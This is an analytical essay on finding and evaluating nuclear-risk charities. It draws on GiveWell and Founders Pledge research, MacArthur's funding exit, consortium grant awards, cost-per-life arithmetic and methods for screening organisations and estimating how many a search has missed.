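In 2014 and early 2015, GiveWell briefly looked at nuclear weapons policy to decide whether to research it further. It spoke with 12 people and estimated that several American foundations together gave about $30 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation and Carnegie Corporation of New York gave about $10 million each. Most of the money paid for policy research and postgraduate training in the United States.

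Groups outside the United States got very little funding, and several interviewees thought that advocacy within the country got too little. GiveWell considered the gap abroad larger but harder to fill, because a foundation with nobody there would struggle to check what its grants achieved. Research about South Asia, where interviewees thought nuclear war was most likely, was already fairly crowded, but much less work was done in the region itself. GiveWell suggested that a donor could fund a nuclear policy centre in Pakistan.

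The ten interviewees GiveWell named all worked for American organisations, at least five of them for grantmakers. They could see that little money went abroad, but they were badly placed to name good foreign groups. Two ran the Ploughshares Fund, the largest funder of nuclear advocacy, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the claim that advocacy was short of money.

For someone looking for lesser-known organisations, the most useful part of the overview may be its reference to the Peace and Security Funders Group's list of the top grant recipients in peace and security in 2008 and 2009. Such a list can include groups that interviewees forget to mention.

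GiveWell compiled its 2014 list of seven groups working on catastrophic risk in general mostly from conversations with Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who each named their own institute.

### What MacArthur left behind

By early 2022 the MacArthur Foundation had decided to stop funding nuclear work. Christian Ruhl, who then managed the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, estimated its past share of the field's funding in a guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023). He puts MacArthur's grants at about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of the $47 million from all philanthropists. He puts the total for 2021 at only $32.1 million, so if MacArthur gave its usual $15 million that year, its share was 47%.

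The field therefore lost between a third and a half of its philanthropic money, which left it with $17 million to $32 million a year. Ruhl used the higher figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he pointed out that the film *Oppenheimer* cost three times as much.

Whether this made donations more valuable depends on which other funding a donor counts. If returns are logarithmic, a fall from $47 million to $32 million makes the next dollar worth about 1.5 times as much. One forum commenter objected that governments also spend about $4 billion a year on nuclear security. MacArthur's $15 million is less than 0.4% of that. But GiveWell found that governments give little support to the kinds of work philanthropists fund, such as advocacy and independent policy research, so government spending on securing uranium doesn't make up for the closure of a think tank.

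Donors can also start with the organisations MacArthur funded before its departure, reportedly nearly 90 of them. These groups had satisfied a professional grantmaker, then lost a source of income for reasons that may have had nothing to do with their work. A donor can ask each one what it had to stop doing and whether anyone has replaced the money. But according to GiveWell, MacArthur concentrated on controlling the materials for making bombs and keeping weapons away from terrorists, so its list of grantees probably leaves out groups that worked on other dangers.

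Ordinary donors had no such list in 2023, when someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum where to donate to reduce nuclear risk, having expected to find recommendations there already. The replies named two funds, three established organisations including NTI, and two grassroots campaigns. Ruhl recommended Longview's nuclear fund and his own, and disclosed that he managed the latter. Another person had looked at Longview's fund but had trouble finding out which groups it supported. None of the replies compared the organisations' costs, reserves or results, so they gave the person who had asked little help in choosing.

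### Founders Pledge's rules for narrowing the field

Ruhl's guide offers more help with choosing. He thinks nobody knows which nuclear projects work, and experts disagree even about whether a country should promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He therefore looks for general features that make one project likely to do more good than another.

The size of the war matters most. Ruhl supposes that a terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war 1 billion, which makes preventing the war 10,000 times as valuable as preventing the attack. Someone could still prefer to work on terrorism if an attack were more likely or easier to prevent, but together those advantages would have to make up a factor of 10,000.

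Deaths may also rise faster than the number of weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people, so 100 similar bombs would kill 7 million to 14 million if deaths rose in proportion. One study Ruhl cites estimates that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 such bombs would kill 27 million people directly, and that smoke from the fires could cool the climate and starve more than 250 million others. Other researchers expect much less cooling. Ruhl answers that halving the estimate would still leave more than 100 million people starving, but some of the studies he lists would justify a far larger cut.

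He also prefers work that could influence how governments spend their money. In the early 1990s, Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur paid for research on securing Soviet nuclear weapons, which probably helped a law on the subject pass Congress. The programme that followed cost over $5 billion and eliminated more than 7,500 warheads. Ruhl puts the grants at up to $10 million and gives them a tenth of the credit, which works out to $50 of government money moved per dollar donated. However, he chose a famous success, and if nine other efforts of the same size achieved nothing, the average across all ten is $5.

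Ruhl's least familiar rule is to favour work "right of boom", meaning work on what happens after someone has used a nuclear weapon. This includes planning how to keep a small nuclear war from growing, how to end it, and how to feed survivors. He searched the nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a public database, and found that this work received at most one-thirtieth of the money, or about $1.6 million of $47 million a year, even when he counted doubtful cases. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme, told Ruhl that even this share would surprise him by being so high.

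Acton also suggested why. People on the left don't want to admit that anyone could control a nuclear war, because this could become an argument for new weapons, while people on the right are afraid of looking like Dr Strangelove. Other critics object, with better reason, that plans for limiting a war might make leaders more willing to start one. Ruhl takes this risk seriously, but replies that wars can also start by accident and that more research could show how large the risk is.

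His suggestion that this neglect could make a donation 30 times as effective is too generous. It would be true only if the value of the next dollar fell in exact proportion to the money already spent, and if this work were as important and as likely to succeed as the rest of the field. If research on ending a nuclear war had a tenth of the usual chance of success, the advantage would shrink to a factor of three. Neglect is a better guide to where to look first, since a searcher who looks in the wrong place loses only a few hours.

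Another neglected area is unofficial diplomacy, in which retired officials and experts from rival states discuss subjects that their governments find hard to raise. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts philanthropic funding for such talks involving the United States at $1 million to $4 million a year. Founders Pledge gave about $930,000 to dialogues in 2025, between a quarter and nearly all of that total. One new funder can end the neglect in an area this small, so a donor should check that the figure is recent.

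### What one grant has to achieve

Ruhl made a rough calculation to see whether nuclear work could be a good use of money. He assumed a world of 9 billion people and considered two catastrophes, one that kills 10% of them and one that kills 95%. He took the yearly chance of each from Metaculus, a forecasting site. He guessed that doubling philanthropic spending for a year, at a cost of $32.1 million, would cut both chances by 1% of their present size.

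*cost per life saved = money spent ÷ (expected deaths per year × proportional cut in risk)*

A forum commenter quoted Ruhl's result as about $1,550 per life. At that price the $32.1 million saves about 20,700 lives, which implies about 2.07 million expected deaths a year from nuclear catastrophes. Ruhl admits that the whole calculation depends on his 1%. He therefore also worked out the break-even point, the smallest cut that would make the money do as much good as giving cash to very poor people. The table instead uses GiveWell's $4,100 per death averted by nets as its benchmark.

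| Cut in one year's nuclear risk | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, Ruhl's guess | 20,700 | $1,550 |
| 0.38%, break-even with nets | 7,800 | $4,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,070 | $15,500 |

No evidence shows which row is closest to the truth, but a donor can apply the same test to a single grant. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave $250,000 to Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, for a new dialogue on nuclear weapons between American, Russian and Chinese experts. To match the nets, the dialogue would have to save 61 lives in expectation, or cut one year's nuclear risk by about one part in 34,000. It is easy to believe that the dialogue would do this, because it might one day help to calm a crisis.

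The grant looks much weaker to someone who counts only existential risk. At Sempere's threshold of $5.4 million per basis point, $250,000 has to remove about 0.046 basis points of risk. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war averages 0.1 basis points a year, so a dialogue whose effect lasted one year would have to remove almost half of that year's risk. If the effect lasted 20 years, the dialogue would have to remove about 2.3% of the risk over that period, which is still a large effect for one series of meetings.

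Ruhl would probably reject Ord's number as too low. He cites Haydn Belfield of CSER, who argues that survivors of a collapse might never rebuild, or might rebuild under a lasting totalitarian government. Ord's figure already covers collapse without recovery, but a reader persuaded by Belfield could reasonably raise it. If nuclear war carried ten times as much existential risk as Ord estimates, the 20-year dialogue would need to remove only 0.23% of that risk.

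Pacific Forum's history shows how much a grant database can add to a funder's own account. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* describes an earlier $200,000 grant that restarted the only US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues when it was close to collapse for lack of money. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists a 24-month general support grant to Pacific Forum that began in December 2022. Both accounts can be true, since general support may not cover an expensive series of meetings. But a donor who reads both will know to ask why Carnegie didn't rescue the dialogue and when Carnegie's grant was due to end.

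Giving to Founders Pledge's fund is simpler, but the fund also supports other work. Only about $690,000 of its $1.68 million in grants for 2025 went to projects mainly about nuclear weapons, and most of the rest concerned AI. On 3 December 2025 the fund held $7.46 million, enough for more than four years of grants at that year's pace. Much of this money was new, since donors had contributed $8.25 million during 2025. Founders Pledge said it would distribute the vast majority of the balance in the coming quarters. Ruhl, whose research shaped the fund's nuclear grants, stopped leading the fund during 2026.

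### Five hundred applications for twelve grants

A funder can also find organisations by inviting applications. In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview, Carnegie Corporation and PAX sapiens formed the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) let anyone request $50,000 to $750,000 over two years. The consortium received nearly 500 applications and chose 12. The awards below come from Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

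| Organisation | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Deterrence and managing escalation | $680,000 |
| New America | Whether deterrence can be restored after it fails | $650,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Verifying the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in space | $600,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modelling the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $487,000 |
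| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating China's nuclear programme from public sources | $473,500 |
| Search for Common Ground | Modelling how to reduce nuclear dangers | $450,000 |
| Inter Mediate | Crisis channels between nuclear rivals | $440,000 |
| Perry World House | Reducing uncertainty between the US and China | $385,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | Preventing Russian opportunism during a second crisis | $317,500 |
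| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Modelling nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | An agenda for China and the West | $190,000 |

The awards total $5.44 million. Many winners are institutions that any expert could have named. Inter Mediate, which arranges back channels between governments, and the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre are less familiar to most donors. An open call may be better at finding new subjects than new organisations. Three of the twelve projects, which received a quarter of the money, concern nuclear weapons in space. Ruhl's 2023 guide lists space technology only among its questions for further research, so a search that followed his priorities closely could have missed all three.

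Funders can use personal contacts to start work that nobody has proposed. After Ruhl found how little research existed on ending a nuclear war, Founders Pledge designed a project with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and gave it $400,000. An open call on some other theme would probably not have attracted it. Personal contacts are also quicker than open calls in a crisis and more suitable for secret diplomacy. Open calls also take up applicants' time. If each of 500 applicants spent 20 hours on a proposal, at $50 an hour, their time was worth $500,000, or about 9% of what the consortium gave away.

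A donor who relies on contacts keeps coming across the same people. Carl Robichaud worked for Carnegie Corporation when GiveWell interviewed him in 2014, and by 2023 he was managing Longview's nuclear fund. Matthew Gentzel, who co-leads Longview's nuclear work, reviewed Ruhl's guide. Longview then supported ten of the consortium's twelve projects and Carnegie supported eight. A donor therefore shouldn't count their approvals as independent.

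Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund is easier to assess now than it was in 2023, because the consortium's list shows some of the work Longview supports. The list doesn't show how much Longview gave to each project, or whether the money came from the fund that is open to the public. Giving What We Can's upcoming evaluation may include these details.

The consortium opened a second call for applications in April 2026. The call raised the maximum grant to $1 million and set a deadline of 29 May, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today's Nuclear Risks*. No awards seem to have been announced by early October. The winners will be worth reading about, but they will have just received a large grant, so a private donor might do better to ask the consortium which project it most regretted rejecting.

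### From a long list to a short one

The same steps work in other fields. A searcher can begin with directories, such as a list of grantees from an association of funders, and then add every recipient in the grant databases of a few large funders. Searching these databases by subject as well as by name helps, as does noting when each grant ends. Project partners are another source, especially for groups abroad. For example, Founders Pledge's list of dialogue grants includes Chinese co-organisers that an American directory would probably leave out.

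The next source is tax filings. American charities above a modest size publish their income, spending and net assets, and private foundations must list every grant they pay. A searcher can use these records to find small groups that a respected foundation has funded for years, and to rule out groups with too much in reserve. The records are little help with a centre inside a university, whose accounts are part of the university's, or with groups in countries that require less disclosure.

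Interviews are most useful after this, when the searcher can show people a list and ask what is missing. Asking which colleagues do valuable work but struggle to raise money will produce better names than asking for the best organisations, because people tend to answer that with the famous ones. GiveWell's experience suggests also interviewing people outside the United States and people who don't work for funders.

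Most candidates should then drop out quickly. If the first tests are quick and reject many groups, fewer groups will need the slower tests. This example uses invented numbers.

| Test | Groups tested | Time for each | Total time | Groups left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still active, and does it work on a large enough danger? | 80 | 10 minutes | 13 hours | 30 |
| Do its accounts show room for more funding? | 30 | 30 minutes | 15 hours | 12 |
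| Does its past work look good, and could it do harm? | 12 | 2 hours | 24 hours | 4 |
| What would it do with the money, and who else might pay? | 4 | 3 hours | 12 hours | 1 or 2 |

The search takes about 64 hours, while running every test on all 80 groups would take more than 450. Dickens saved time the same way when he reviewed AI policy groups.

Quick tests also reject good organisations. If each of the first three tests wrongly removes a fifth of the good groups that reach it, only about half of them get to the final stage. A small charity with an outdated website could easily be rejected this way. Evaluators can guard against this by picking two or three rejected groups at random and investigating them fully. If one turns out to be excellent, the tests are too strict.

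### Estimating how many are missing

A searcher can estimate how many organisations are on none of the lists with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked.

Suppose one directory lists 60 nuclear organisations, another lists 40, and 20 appear on both. Half of the shorter list is also on the longer one. If the shorter list is a fair sample of the whole field, the longer one contains about half of the field, so the field has about 120 organisations.

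*estimated total = first list × second list ÷ names on both*

The two lists together contain 80 different names (60 + 40 − 20), which leaves about 40 that neither compiler found.

The formula assumes that the compilers worked independently. Suppose the second one copied eight of the shared names from the first. Without those eight, the second list has 32 names and the overlap is 12, so the estimate rises to 160 organisations, 80 of them unseen. Even without copying, fame also lowers the estimate, because everyone remembers the same big groups and this makes the overlap too large. The estimate can be too high if one directory covers universities and the other covers campaigners, because they will share few names however complete they are.

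GiveWell (2014) published notes from its conversations with Shulman and Baum, which allow a small test of the formula on real data. Shulman named five organisations and Baum named six, with three on both lists. They named eight between them and the formula gives 10, so about two were missing. I wouldn't put much trust in that figure. The true number was probably higher, because both men belonged to the same small community, and the three names they shared were their own two institutes and the new centre at Cambridge.

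Even a good estimate of the number of unseen organisations doesn't measure their quality. Forty unseen organisations might include an excellent one, or they might be unseen because they have no staff and publish nothing. If a searcher investigates ten newly found organisations and none passes the quickest check, the rest are unlikely to be worth much effort.

### When a small donor should stop

If the donor's time is worth $30 an hour, the 64-hour search costs about $1,900. The donor could instead give to a fund at once and add that $1,900 to the gift. To justify the search, someone with $500 to give would need to find an organisation almost five times as cost-effective as the fund. With $5,000 to give, the organisation would have to be about 40% more cost-effective than the fund, and with $500,000, less than 0.5% more.

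Each extra batch of organisations also adds less than the one before. Suppose an organisation one standard deviation above the median is three times as cost-effective as the median one. The best of 80 will then typically be about a third more cost-effective than the best of 40. But the searcher won't reliably recognise the best one. If errors in judging organisations are as large as the real differences between them, doubling the list makes the final choice only about 23% more cost-effective. If the second 40 take another 32 hours, worth $960, investigating them is worthwhile only for a gift of more than about $4,200.

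Donors below that level can share the work. Ten people with $5,000 each could divide one search and publish their notes, including which organisations they rejected and why. The person who asked for nuclear recommendations in 2023 could have started from notes like these, even if they were a year or two old. A donor with one free evening could pick a former MacArthur grantee or a less familiar grant recipient, read its latest accounts, and ask what it would do with a gift of the size they plan to make. Some organisations will answer that $500 is too little to change their plans, in which case a fund is the better choice.
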